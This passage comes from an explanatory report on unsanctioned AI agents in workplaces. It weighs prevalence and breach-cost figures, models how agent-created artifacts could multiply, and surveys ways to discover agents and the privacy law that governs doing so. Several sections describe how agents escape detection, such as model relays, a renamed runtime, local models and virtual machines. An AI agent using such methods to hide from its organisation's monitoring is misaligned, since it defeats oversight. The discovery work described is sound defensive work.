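| Verizon | 67% | AI users on company devices | People using non-corporate accounts | Not separated |
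| IBM, via Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* | 43% | Organisations that suffered a breach | Security incidents involving shadow AI | Not separated |
| Reco | 414 per 1,000 employees | Small and mid-size companies | Unsanctioned AI tools | Both, with browser extensions and MCP servers |
| Security vendor, via Canale and Soulis | 50.8% | Developers in nearly 10,000 environments | People with at least one MCP server installed | Equipment for agents, approved or not |
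| Cloud Security Alliance | 43% | Surveyed organisations | Organisations where over half of employees regularly use agents | Agents, approved or not |

None of these figures measures the share of companies, employees or devices with an unsanctioned agent. Those that clearly cover agents don't distinguish approved agents from unapproved ones, and most of the figures on approval group agents with chatbots. Reco's figure comes closest, but it counts a browser extension that rewrites emails the same as an agent with access to the ledger.

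Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), also misreports a figure from the company's own report by presenting it as the use of unapproved AI. The report says that 45% of employees regularly use AI "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. The 67% of AI users on non-corporate accounts is better evidence of unapproved use. If both percentages described the same workforce, about 30% of employees would be regular users on non-corporate accounts, but Verizon does not combine them. Netskope, another security vendor, found 47% of generative AI users on personal accounts over almost the same period, according to Frost, who works for the security company Armata. The 67% and 47% figures may differ because the vendors have different customers.

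Reco's figure of 414 counts tools rather than employees, so in a company of 1,000 it could mean 414 employees with one tool each or about 40 with ten each. The figure's origin is also unclear, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* says Reco's usage data came from large enterprises but describes the 414 as an estimate for smaller ones. Reco's claim that half of agent tools can run shell commands is based on 500 MCP servers that SC Media says were available on npm, a public software library, so it does not show how often companies use those servers.

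Surveys and measurements can also differ widely on how much people use AI at all. In BlackFog's survey, 86% said they used AI tools for work at least weekly. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from the vendor LayerX, puts the share of employees using AI each week at nearly 20%. Survey respondents may be unusually keen on AI, and LayerX may not monitor every tool employees use. Akamai's measure counts people who write prompts, so it is also a poor guide to how common scheduled agents are.

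Half of the developers in the sample had at least one MCP server that agents can use, which is the best evidence that agents are common among developers. The same vendor found some of these servers outside companies' central inventories, and reports that security teams see only about a third of their organisation's AI use. That second figure measures whether security teams know about the AI, not whether it was approved, and it comes from customers who had bought a discovery product. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for non-developers, such as accounts staff.

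### What shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach

Articles often claim that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach, a figure from IBM's 2025 study. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* explains that the figure compares organisations that had high levels of shadow AI with those that had little or none.

IBM did not update the comparison in its 2026 press release, and neither Emerging Europe nor Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives a new value in its account of the full study. Adebayo's article still used the old number in September 2026, and TechRadar's contributor credits it to research by Netwrix.

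IBM did publish a different comparison:

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share reporting incidents involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Difference | $0.19 million | $0.40 million |

The average for all breaches includes those involving shadow AI, which makes the difference look smaller. If 43% of the breaches in the 2026 average involved shadow AI, the others cost about $4.69 million on average, a difference of about $700,000. The closeness to $670,000 is a coincidence, because the two figures compare different groups.

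IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) claims that shadow AI is "driving up breach costs", but the study cannot establish that shadow AI caused the extra cost in either figure. Emerging Europe points out that Ponemon did not draw a statistical sample, extrapolated costs instead of taking them from financial records, and examined each factor in isolation. Large companies might have more unapproved tools and more customer records to lose. An expensive breach also tends to get a longer investigation, which is more likely to turn up an unapproved tool.

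The rise from 20% to 43% should also be interpreted carefully, since each year's study covers different organisations. All of them had suffered a breach, so the 43% does not apply to companies in general. A company should not expect to save $670,000 by removing its unsanctioned agents, though it may have other good reasons to remove them.

### Could agents make shadow IT grow exponentially?

Canale and Soulis argue that unsanctioned agents could multiply much faster than earlier shadow IT. Their argument has three premises.

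- Agents make it almost free to create a tool. In a McKinsey survey from 2026, nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software because it could build the product with coding agents. A randomised trial found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower on mature code, but Canale and Soulis reply that the relevant cost is that of a small new tool that is good enough for one person.
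- Agents act without waiting for IT. They can install packages, start MCP servers and schedule scripts, all with the user's rights.
- Some of the things agents create are agents too, or automations that call a model, and can create more without a person's involvement.

They call the scripts, automations and servers that agents leave behind artifacts. Let *X*ₜ be the number of unapproved artifacts in month *t*, and *A*ₜ the number of employees using unapproved agents. Each of those employees creates *ρ* artifacts a month through an agent. A share *φ* of existing artifacts is agentic, and each of these creates *σ* new ones a month. The organisation loses a share *δ* each month, because it finds and retires them or because people abandon them. Then

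*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X*ₜ + *ρA*ₜ.

If *σφ* is less than *δ*, the number of artifacts levels off once everyone who wants an agent has one. If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, artifacts multiply faster than they disappear, so their number grows exponentially.

In the illustrative case, *ρ* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.05, and the share of employees using unapproved agents rises towards 100%, following 1 − *e*^(−0.1*t*). The published results imply that *σφ* is 0.10, as it would be if, for example, one artifact in five were agentic and each of those made a new artifact every two months. The table shows the number of artifacts per employee calculated from these equations, starting from zero. The classic case has no agents, and employees adopt 0.05 unapproved tools a month.

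| Time | Classic shadow IT, 5% retired a month | Agents, 5% retired a month | Agents, 15% retired a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 0.7 | 28 | 7.0 |
| 5 years | 0.9 | 112 | 9.1 |
| Eventually | 1 | No limit | 10 |

With agents and a 5% retirement rate, existing artifacts increase by a net 5% a month, which alone would double their number about every 14 months. Tripling the retirement rate stops the exponential growth, but the organisation still ends up with ten times as many artifacts as in the classic case.

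Canale and Soulis chose these values to illustrate the model, and they say they know of no measurement of *σ*, the rate at which agentic artifacts create others without a person involved. They do not claim that any organisation has crossed the threshold. The model is also linear and omits limits such as computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks, so its figure of 112 artifacts per employee is not a realistic forecast for any company.

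Abandonment could weaken the argument further, because many scripts that agents write are for a single job. If people abandoned half of all artifacts every month, *σφ* would have to exceed 0.5 for exponential growth. But the model treats an abandoned artifact as gone, while a forgotten agent may still have a valid OAuth grant to somebody's mailbox, which the company has to revoke for security.

The model is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for forecasting. The number of people using unapproved agents affects the number of artifacts but not the threshold. Persuading employees to switch to approved agents would slow the growth without necessarily ending it. Approved agents can also create unapproved ones, like the reminder script, and the equation does not include those.

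### Bans and approved alternatives

The NCSC published its advice on shadow AI on 7 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it told organisations to aim to reduce shadow AI rather than eliminate it. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommended an open dialogue about the tools staff want, with clear limits on how to use them securely. ITPro's headline describes this as a call for a crackdown, but the article quotes the NCSC saying it does not want individuals to stop using AI.

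DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* makes the common case against bans. When a company forbids a useful tool and offers nothing in its place, it argues, employees continue to use AI, and the company loses the ability to monitor them. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin:

- TechRadar's contributor cites a survey by Software AG in which 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. Durbin (2025), in *Shadow AI*, gives the same percentage for knowledge workers who would not give up AI. Both are statements of intention.
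- The TechRadar article also says unauthorised use fell by 89% at a healthcare system that replaced its ban with approved tools. It does not name the organisation or explain how anyone measured the fall.
- Canale and Soulis cite a study that found a ban would leave almost as much risk as basic measures. That result comes from a model with chosen parameters, not from companies that tried a ban.
- Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a public chatbot. This shows why a company might want a ban, but not whether the ban worked.

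If 71% of employees used unapproved tools and 46% of those continued after a ban, about 33% of employees would still be using them. The ban would have cut use by more than half, so the 46% figure, taken at face value, is not a strong argument against bans. However, the remaining users would have a stronger reason to hide their use, and they might include the people with the riskiest agents. Nobody has measured that trade-off for agents.

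Approving a product doesn't always stop employees from using an unapproved version of it. Some of BlackFog's respondents used free versions of products their companies had approved, perhaps because they had no licence or found the company version slower. The company also has to make the approved account easy to get and check whether people use it.

A narrower ban would make the dispute easier to settle. Banning all AI would deprive the accounts department of a lot of useful help, and the company could not fully enforce it. The company could instead ban agents that install public skills on computers with access to payments, which would remove a serious danger with little loss of useful help. It could also provide an approved agent for routine tasks and promise to answer requests for other tools within a week. It should also require approval for any agent that an approved agent creates, if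 the new one will keep running.

Employees need a safe way to report the agents they already have. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems. After finding them, the organisations phased them out, replaced them, or kept them under the management of IT or the business. A clerk who uses a reminder script is more likely to report it if the organisation might let them keep it.

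## Where unsanctioned agents leave evidence

Some employees will not report their agents, and others have forgotten they have them, so a company also has to look for agents itself. It collects evidence of agents from several sources, merges the records of the same agent, and removes those already in its approved inventory. Someone then has to decide what to do about each agent that remains.

### Collecting, merging and subtracting

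Suppose one week's search of the accounts department produces five records.

| Source | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Mail provider's consent log | A clerk allowed "MailHelper" to read and send her mail |
| Web proxy | The clerk's laptop sent data to a model provider at 2 a.m. every night |
| Process log | A Python program on the same laptop started at 2 a.m. every night |
| Software inventory | The same laptop has the coding agent Claude Code |
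| Ledger log | The invoice agent's service account ran 2,400 queries |

The first three records probably describe one agent, the clerk's reminder script, because the user, laptop and times match. That makes three agents in total. The invoice agent is approved, which leaves the script and Claude Code, though Claude Code may have an approval that nobody entered in the inventory.

Merging requires a rule for what counts as one agent. Microsoft defines an agent found on a computer as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders for one user on one laptop is a single entry. This keeps the list short, but an approved project and an unapproved one can end up in the same entry. The rule also doesn't work for agents that run on an outside company's servers, since they have no device. An enterprise could identify those by the application's identifier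 and the account it connects to.

Subtracting approved programs from the list of discovered ones can also hide unsanctioned use. Software from Runlayer, a security vendor, labels newly discovered AI programs "Shadow" until an administrator marks them as "Managed". If a company subtracts every copy of Claude Code because one team has permission to use it, the list will also leave out the copy that a clerk runs through a personal account.

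The company should also look for approved agents that no source found. Some will have stopped running. The rest are agents the search missed, and counting them is an easy way to test it. If a company has 40 approved agents in use and its sources find 31, the search's recall for approved agents is about 78%. Recall is probably lower for unapproved agents, which are less likely to use company accounts and well-known products.

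### Web proxies and cloud-access brokers

A web proxy relays employees' requests to the internet and logs them. A cloud access security broker (CASB) compares such logs with a catalogue of known applications. The State University of New York's *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026) gives administrators a procedure for this. They filter a dashboard by the application types "Artificial Intelligence" and "MCP Servers" to see which services people use, who uses them, and how much data goes in each direction. The dashboard shows only the last 24 hours unless the administrator changes the period, so an agent that runs once a week would be missing from it six days out of seven.

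Administrators can use the catalogue in Microsoft's broker to mark each application as sanctioned or unsanctioned and to set policies that keep looking for new ones. Canale and Soulis report that the catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications but, by design, cannot discover any others.

Proxies and brokers are good at finding chatbots that people open in a browser, and they can find agents that call a well-known model provider. But if an approved coding agent and a home-made script on the same laptop call the same provider, the log often doesn't show which program made each connection. A laptop at home may bypass the company's network unless it runs software that sends its traffic through the proxy. A model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic to log.

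An agent can also reach its model through a relay, a server that forwards requests under a different domain name. The log then contains the relay's name, which may look harmless. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer encryption standard, also hides the server's name from the network, although the server's address or an unencrypted name lookup can still reveal it.

### OAuth grants and administration logs

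An email summariser that runs on its maker's servers may never start a program on a company laptop. The best evidence of it is the OAuth grant in the mail provider's records. Unlike a proxy log, the grant also shows what the application is allowed to do.

A grant does not show whether the application uses a language model. A calendar tool and an agent may hold identical permissions, so someone has to look up unfamiliar names. It makes sense to start with grants that let an application both read and send mail. Grants can also outlive the agents that used them, which inflates the count until someone revokes them.

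Other agents work without a grant. The clerk could give a script her password, or let it read files already downloaded to her laptop. If she connects an agent to a personal mailbox and forwards invoices there, the grant appears only in her personal account.

Platforms for building agents have more complete records because every agent on the platform needs it to run. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, its Defender security software detects all the custom agents that a company's staff have built in Copilot Studio, provided the company has the right licences and has switched the preview on. Microsoft's administration website also shows each agent's publisher and owner, which helps when an owner has left. Neither record covers agents that staff build on another vendor's platform.

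### Cloud accounts and API keys

Developers can also run agents in the company's cloud accounts. Microsoft says Defender can find agents built with its own Foundry platform, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. This works because those agents are resources of a recognisable type. If an agent is written as ordinary code and runs on a rented server, that server looks like any other in the cloud provider's records. The company can also search only the cloud accounts it knows about, though expense claims may reveal others.

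An API key is a secret code that identifies a paying customer to a model provider. If each approved agent has its own key, the provider's usage records can reveal agents that appear in no other source. For example, if the invoice agent works only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. but its key is used at 2 a.m., someone has probably copied the key into another program. If ten programs shared that key, nobody would notice the extra use.

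Usage records show how much a program uses a model, not what the program does with the output. A script that translates product descriptions could use an API key as heavily as an agent that drafts payments. Keys that employees buy themselves do not appear in the company's records.

### Software inventories and Microsoft's discovery of local agents

Many companies already run security software that lists the programs on every laptop. According to Canale and Soulis, the software builds the list from the Windows registry and files on disk, and refreshes it every few hours. The list includes commercial agents that have an installer. It does not show whether anyone uses them, and it omits scripts, which need no installer.

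Microsoft has added a separate inventory of agents to Defender. Unlike an ordinary software inventory, it identifies some agents when their process runs. According to Microsoft, each record contains the agent's name, version and process, its device and user, the dates when Defender first detected it and last updated the record, and the MCP servers in its configuration. The record also shows whether the agent has "auto-approve" switched on, a setting that lets it act without asking the user each time.

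Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, explains how Defender then maps what an agent can reach. In his example, ChatGPT's desktop application has no cloud permissions of its own, but the account associated with it can reach stored files, servers and an encryption key. This is the same search for effective permissions described earlier, but it starts from an agent that nobody registered. The results need checking because one of Microsoft's sample queries links an agent to every user with credentials on its device. On a shared computer, that query can list people who have never run the agent.

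The inventory depends on a list of known agents, which has grown quickly. An early preview of Microsoft's shadow AI page, a related feature of its administration website, could detect only OpenClaw. In June, Shteinberg said Defender covered more than 20 types of local agent on Windows and macOS. By October, Microsoft had added 35 types, for a total of 60, according to JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026), a Brazilian press report. An agent added to the list in October could have been running since the spring without appearing in the inventory.

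Home-made agents have no product name, so a longer list of product names will not help detect them. Canale and Soulis say that, to their knowledge, Microsoft's documentation describes no way to detect such agents.

The documented requirements also exclude some devices. The company needs a particular licence, and Microsoft's antivirus has to run in active mode, so discovery may miss a laptop that relies on another maker's antivirus. According to the same documentation, discovery of local agents does not include alerts or an assessment of their security posture. Shteinberg suggests that security teams write their own alert rules, for example for a new agent with auto-approve on a device tied to a powerful account.

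### Process and network telemetry

Telemetry is a continuous record of events on a computer. Microsoft's Sysmon tool, for example, can log every program that starts, every network connection, and every domain name lookup, along with the program responsible. Canale and Soulis suggest, but did not test, a rule that flags a program when it looks up the address of a model service and then starts a command shell. Such a rule could catch a script that runs for five seconds, which a periodic scan would usually miss.

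A connection record may contain only a numerical address, which may not be enough to identify the service. Many model providers use content-delivery networks, which serve unrelated websites from the same addresses. Anthropic is an exception because it publishes address ranges reserved for its API. For most other providers, software must match the address with a recent name lookup to identify the service the program contacted.

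The company also needs a list of names to look for. Canale and Soulis compiled a catalogue of 184 entries, including model makers, resellers that offer many companies' models, and relays. They found that an earlier version lacked one of Anthropic's published ranges, so even a well-known provider can be missing.

Telemetry can also miss agents. A program that uses a model on the same machine makes no outside connection, although it may connect to a port (a numbered channel on the computer) that such models commonly use. An agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, does not appear among the host's processes. Telemetry from every laptop takes a lot of storage, and most of it describes ordinary work. Chat programs and agents may both connect to a model, so a connection alone does not show that a program acts on the model's answers.

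### MCP configuration files

Agent software usually keeps a file that lists the MCP servers it can use. According to Canale and Soulis, Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have such a file in the user's personal folder. Security software can read this file even when the agent isn't running, so it can find agents that nobody has used recently. The file also helps show what the agent can reach. The security team should review an agent whose file lists the ledger server before one that can only check the weather.

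Many agents also read MCP settings from a project's own folder, so a scan that covers only personal folders misses those. A file can be left over from a program the employee has removed. The program that a file or folder points to may also change. Canale and Soulis used one folder as evidence of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, then discovered that a different part of Copilot had started to use it.

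Settings that redirect an agent to another model service are also useful evidence. If a variable on the clerk's laptop points to an unknown domain, the program that uses it may be reaching a model through a relay. A script with the relay's address in its code leaves no such setting.

Configuration files are also valuable to attackers. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists discovering and modifying an agent's configuration as techniques. Because the files can contain access keys, a company that collects these files should keep the server names and discard the keys.

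### Encrypted-traffic analysis

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or timing. Many assistants send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, so the size of each encrypted piece can reveal the length of a word. Canale and Soulis cite a study that used this leak to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

Traffic fingerprinting applies the same idea to identify software. A classifier learns the traffic patterns of known agents or models, then checks new traffic for them. Canale and Soulis cite one system that identified which agent produced a traffic recording with an F1-score of 0.866, a measure that combines precision and recall. Another study identified models with 97.7% balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each category averaged across all categories.

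A detector that scores well at distinguishing models may still be poor at picking agents out of all of a company's traffic. As with hijacked sessions, the base rate matters. If 1% of connections came from agents, and a detector caught 97.7% of them and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others, only about 30% of its alerts would be correct. The detector would also need a recording point on the network and retraining when agents change, and it would not identify the program or the user.

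Fingerprinting may help with traffic from devices where the company cannot install software. On other devices, endpoint records are usually easier to act on and don't involve analysing traffic that may reveal what employees are asking about.

### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the agents found on Windows computers into nine classes and the evidence into six layers:

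- **Identity** is the program's name, location and digital signature.
- **Runtime** covers running processes, including any command shells they start.
- **Network** covers connections and the services at the other end.
- **Installation** covers records of installed programs, extensions and packages.
- **Configuration** covers settings, MCP files and downloaded models.
- **History** covers traces of past use, such as the date when an agent's history folder last changed.

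In the table, "main" marks a primary signal, "some" a secondary or occasional one, and a dash no signal specific to that class.

| Class | Identity | Runtime | Network | Installation | Configuration | History |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command-line coding agents (Claude Code) | Main | Main | Main | Some | Main | Main |
| Desktop agents (Claude Desktop) | Main | Some | Main | Main | Main | Main |
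| AI code editors (Cursor) | Main | Some | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Agents inside code editors (GitHub Copilot) | Some | Some | Main | Main | Main | Some |
| Software that runs local models (Ollama) | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Browsers with agents (Perplexity Comet) | Main | Some | – | Main | Some | Main |
| Frameworks for building agents (CrewAI) | – | Some | Main | Main | Some | – |
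| Home-made agents | – | Main | Main | – | Some | – |
| Supporting software (MCP servers) | Some | Main | Some | Some | Main | – |

Browsers have a dash under "Network" partly by design. Canale and Soulis leave browser traffic to web proxies because attributing every chatbot visit would flood the results. The classes also overlap, which is another reason to merge records. Claude Code, for example, can run inside a code editor and start MCP servers, so one agent can produce evidence in three rows.

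Canale and Soulis compared two agents on the same computer. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers:

- its process, which they identified from the program's location;
- the command shells it ran;
- a connection to Anthropic's API;
- an editor extension, a software package and a launcher script;
- folders of settings and data;
- a recent change to its history folder.

The other agent was a short Python script that behaved similarly. It left evidence in only two layers: a connection to the same API and a command shell. Windows identified the program as python.exe, which runs every Python script on the machine. If either the connection or the shell had been missing, a scan could not have recognised the script as an agent.

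Claude Code may leave several traces after someone uninstalls it, while a script-based agent that an employee wrote can disappear from view as soon as it stops running. A company that relies on software inventories will therefore know most about commercial products and may conclude that its employees build very few agents themselves.

### Estimating how many agents the search missed

Comparing two incomplete searches can give a rough idea of how many agents both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then later check how many in a second catch have marks.

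Suppose a company's software inventory lists 120 agents, its telemetry shows 90, and 60 appear in both. Together, the two sources show 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents. The inventory lists 60 of the 90 agents in the telemetry, or two thirds. If it also lists two thirds of all the company's agents, the total is 120 ÷ ⅔ = 180, and 30 agents appear in neither source.

In general, if the sources find *n*₁ and *n*₂ agents and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

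*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Even in this simple case, chance makes the estimate uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 161 to 198 agents, so the number missed could be anywhere from 11 to 48.

The formula assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an agent found by one is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. This is rarely true of agents, because well-known commercial products are easy to find in both an inventory and telemetry, while home-made scripts are harder to find in either. The overlap, *m*, is then larger than independent sources would produce, and since *m* is the denominator, the estimate is smaller.

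The error can be serious. Suppose the company also has 100 scripts that neither source can detect. The counts are still 120, 90 and 60, so the estimate is still 180, but the true total is 280. For a milder case, let *k* be the number of times more often telemetry finds an agent that the inventory has found than it finds agents in general. The total becomes

*N* = *k* × *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

If *k* is 1.5, the total is 270, and the sources have missed 120 agents instead of 30. The company can't calculate *k* from the two lists, because *k* depends on the agents on neither.

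Sources that specialise in different agents cause the opposite error. OAuth grants mostly reveal agents on outside servers, while a software inventory reveals those on laptops. If the two sources found 120 and 90 agents with only 5 in common, the formula would give an implausible total of 2,160. Failing to match records of the same agent also inflates the estimate. If the company misses 10 of the 60 matches, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises from 180 to 216.

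The company can reduce these errors by estimating commercial products and scripts separately, using records from the same period. A better check is to search a random sample of laptops by hand, with the users' help. Suppose the search finds 20 agents, 12 of which the routine sources had already found. The sources' recall is then about 60%, and if the 150 agents they found are all on laptops, the total is about 250. The sample is small, so the true total could plausibly be from about 185 to 415. But the laptops were chosen at random, so this estimate does not depend on two automated sources having different blind spots.

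None of these methods shows where the missing agents are. A high estimate is a reason to add a source that covers scripts, or to ask employees again, before reporting that the inventory is complete.

### Discovery as employee monitoring

A list of the agents on employees' laptops also reveals what those employees do, though some methods of finding agents reveal much more than others.

| Method | What the company collects | What it can reveal about an employee |
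| --- | --- | --- |
| Software inventory | Product names and versions | Which tools the employee installed |
| Hourly scan for running agents | Tool, user and time | When the employee works with an agent |
| Web proxy | Destinations and data volumes | Which services the employee uses, and how heavily |
| Traffic analysis | Packet sizes and timing | Possibly the topics of prompts |
| Runtime protection | Prompts, tool calls and tool responses | What the employee asked for and what the agent read |

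A company can discover agents without reading prompts. The detector that Canale and Soulis built records that an API key exists but not its value, and it keeps only the domain of a model service's address. To check whether an agent was used recently, it reads the date on the history folder without opening the conversations inside. Microsoft's runtime protection, by contrast, inspects the user's prompt and the agent's tool calls and responses to look for hidden instructions. A company can reasonably want both, but permission for discovery should not automatically cover runtime inspection.

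An hourly scan that finds the clerk's agent at 9 a.m., noon and 11 p.m. starts to record her working day, even though each result looks harmless on its own. An inventory needs only the dates when the agent first and last appeared, so the company could delete the hourly results after a short time.

#### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company can link such records to a person. Canale and Soulis, who are not giving formal legal advice, read it as placing these duties on an employer:

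- have a legal basis, typically a legitimate interest in securing the company's systems;
- collect only the data necessary for that purpose;
- tell employees about the collection;
- assess the effect on employees beforehand if the risk to their rights is likely to be high.

Companies are advised to assume that hourly scans of every laptop require an impact assessment. Consent is usually a poor legal basis for monitoring because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. An employee who clicks "I understand" on a notice confirms receiving the information but does not consent to monitoring. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks and need another legal basis.

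National labour law may add to these duties. In France, an employer must tell employees about a monitoring device before using it to collect information about them. A company with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult its works council before introducing the device. The French data-protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work.

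A report without names can still contain personal data. A laptop usually belongs to one person, so a list of devices with OpenClaw installed effectively identifies their users.

#### Silent scans and notices

Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, says that scans for local agents run silently and that "end users are not notified or affected". By contrast, when Canale and Soulis's detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that names the agent, links to the company's policy and gives a contact address. The employee has to tick a box before closing it.

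Silent scans avoid interrupting people over false alarms, and they don't warn someone who is deliberately hiding an agent. But most people with unsanctioned agents are not hiding them, and a silent scan gives those people no chance to correct the problem. A company can use a notice to tell an employee that a policy exists and which tools are acceptable. It also gets a record that it showed the notice, though another program running under the employee's account could forge the acknowledgement.

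The notice reappears after every hourly scan while the agent is present, which could be eight times in a working day. People who see it that often will soon tick the box without reading it. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that companies will probably want fewer notices.

Under the French rules, a company could run a silent scan, meaning one without pop-up windows, but only after telling employees about it and consulting the works council where the law requires it. Canale and Soulis recommend a silent first phase of this kind to measure false alarms and complete the list of approved tools.

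After that phase, the company could show one notice for each new agent and repeat it when the policy changes. The notice should include a way to request approval. The clerk with the reminder script could then say what it does and who looks after it, information that a scan of her laptop can't provide.

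## Whether behaviour alone can identify an agent

A scan of the clerk's laptop can recognise Claude Code by its name and folders, but her reminder script runs as python.exe. Security software has long caught unknown malware by its actions, and the same method could be applied to home-made agents. Many agents keep a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages, but Canale and Soulis argue that this pattern is not enough to identify an agent because ordinary programs do the same.

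### The behavioural-twin argument

Their argument has three premises:

1. Everything a detector can observe about a running program is either identity or behaviour. Identity is any text that names a piece of software or a service, such as a publisher, a package or a web domain. Behaviour is everything else, including the programs it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections.
2. Two programs can behave identically while contacting different services.
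3. A detector that reads only behaviour gives the same answer for both programs.

Behavioural twins are two programs with identical observable behaviour, of which one is an agent and the other is not. A purely behavioural detector must be wrong about one of them. In symbols, the observable features of a program *p* are

*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*)),

where *β* is behaviour and *ι* is identity. If *a* and *b* are twins, then *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) and *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). For any detector *f* that depends only on *β*, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*).

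Suppose a Python script keeps a connection open to Anthropic's API and passes commands to a shell. If someone replaces Anthropic's address with that of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the script now does ordinary automation, but it uses the same shell and connects in the same pattern. A behavioural detector would therefore flag both versions or neither.

Only the second premise depends on what real software does. The third is true by definition, and Canale and Soulis themselves call the result trivial. The first is also true by definition, though it classifies some things oddly. They count generic names such as python.exe as behaviour, because these show what kind of process is running rather than which product it is. The text of a prompt would also have to count as behaviour, since it doesn't name a program or a service.

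### How much do agents and other programs overlap?

It is easy to build a harmless program that behaves exactly like an agent, but most harmless programs only resemble one. For example, the command npm install, which developers use to add JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and can run scripts in a command shell. A code editor with a built-in terminal also keeps network connections open and starts shells. Canale and Soulis say that build tools do the same kinds of things as agents, but with different timing and volume.

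The overlap measure used earlier for tool calls shows how much such resemblance matters. Let *O* be the overlap between agents and harmless programs in their patterns of behaviour. Any detector that reads only those patterns has a recall *r* and a false-positive rate *f* that satisfy

*r* − *f* ≤ 1 − *O*.

Exact twins have an overlap of 1, so a detector that catches 80% of the agents also flags at least 80% of their twins. At an overlap of 0.6, the same detector would flag at least 40% of harmless programs. At 0.1, the formula no longer rules out a good detector.

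Recording more features can reduce the overlap between agents and ordinary automation but never increase it. The argument is therefore strongest against simple rules. Its strength against better ones depends on how much overlap remains, which nobody appears to have measured.

### Could richer behaviour separate them?

Canale and Soulis concede that behaviour alone might identify an agent. Many models send their answers as a stream of small pieces, which may be visible in an agent's traffic, and the agent may start its next command as soon as an answer ends. A script that queries a package index would normally show neither pattern. Both patterns are behavioural, so a detector could use them without knowing which service the program had contacted.

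Research on encrypted traffic supports part of this idea. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that used only the size, direction and timing of packets, with all network addresses hidden. The classifier told ten models apart with 97.7% balanced accuracy. But every sample came from one of those ten models, running on the researchers' own server. A classifier trained this way has no category for other traffic, such as an npm install, so it would label that traffic as one of the ten models.

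*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines agents hosted on ChatGPT. In the recordings, a web search produced separate bursts of traffic for finding and summarising pages, while a text-only conversation produced fairly even traffic. The researchers' software, AgentPrint, identified the type of activity with 94.1% accuracy, which suggests that traffic can help to separate an agent from a chat program. However, AgentPrint relies on the observer already knowing when the user is contacting the provider, for instance from the provider's addresses, so it uses evidence of identity as well as behaviour. The researchers also did not test it on ordinary automation.

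*FP-Agent* (2026) studied how agents type, scroll and move the mouse on websites, and found this behaviour more useful than technical details of the browser for telling agents from people. It reports that some agents press keys a few milliseconds apart and others fill in a whole field at once. An ordinary test script can do the same. One of the agents, Skyvern, works through Playwright, a general tool for automating browsers, so its typing may show only that the input is automated.

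*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) separates traditional bots from web agents. It studies detection by websites, which can observe much less about their visitors than an employer can observe on its own laptops. It found that fingerprinting the encrypted connection offers limited protection against automation that runs a complete browser.

#### Reading the messages

Some software avoids the problem by reading what a program sends. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a collector that copies messages just before encryption and just after decryption, and recognises prompts and responses by keywords. The collector labels each new, independent prompt and applies the same label to the programs, files and connections that the prompt leads to. *AgentSight* (2025) likewise combines intercepted messages with a record of the requests programs make to the operating system.

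In principle, this would separate the two versions of the Python script, because a request for package data is not a prompt. It might also expose an agent that uses an unknown relay. But it requires the company's software to read employees' prompts, which other ways of finding agents can avoid. The collector also has to attach to the right encryption functions, so it could miss a home-made agent that uses an unusual library.

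### Why identity alone also fails

As noted earlier, a connection to a model service does not distinguish an agent from a chat program.

A program's name is also incomplete evidence, because home-made scripts have no product name and other programs are easy to rename. Canale and Soulis ran an agent using a copy of the Node.js runtime renamed updater.exe, and a check of known program names did not recognise the agent.

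| Evidence | What it can help to separate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs started and connections open | Programs that act from those that only chat | Build tools and scripts show the same pattern |
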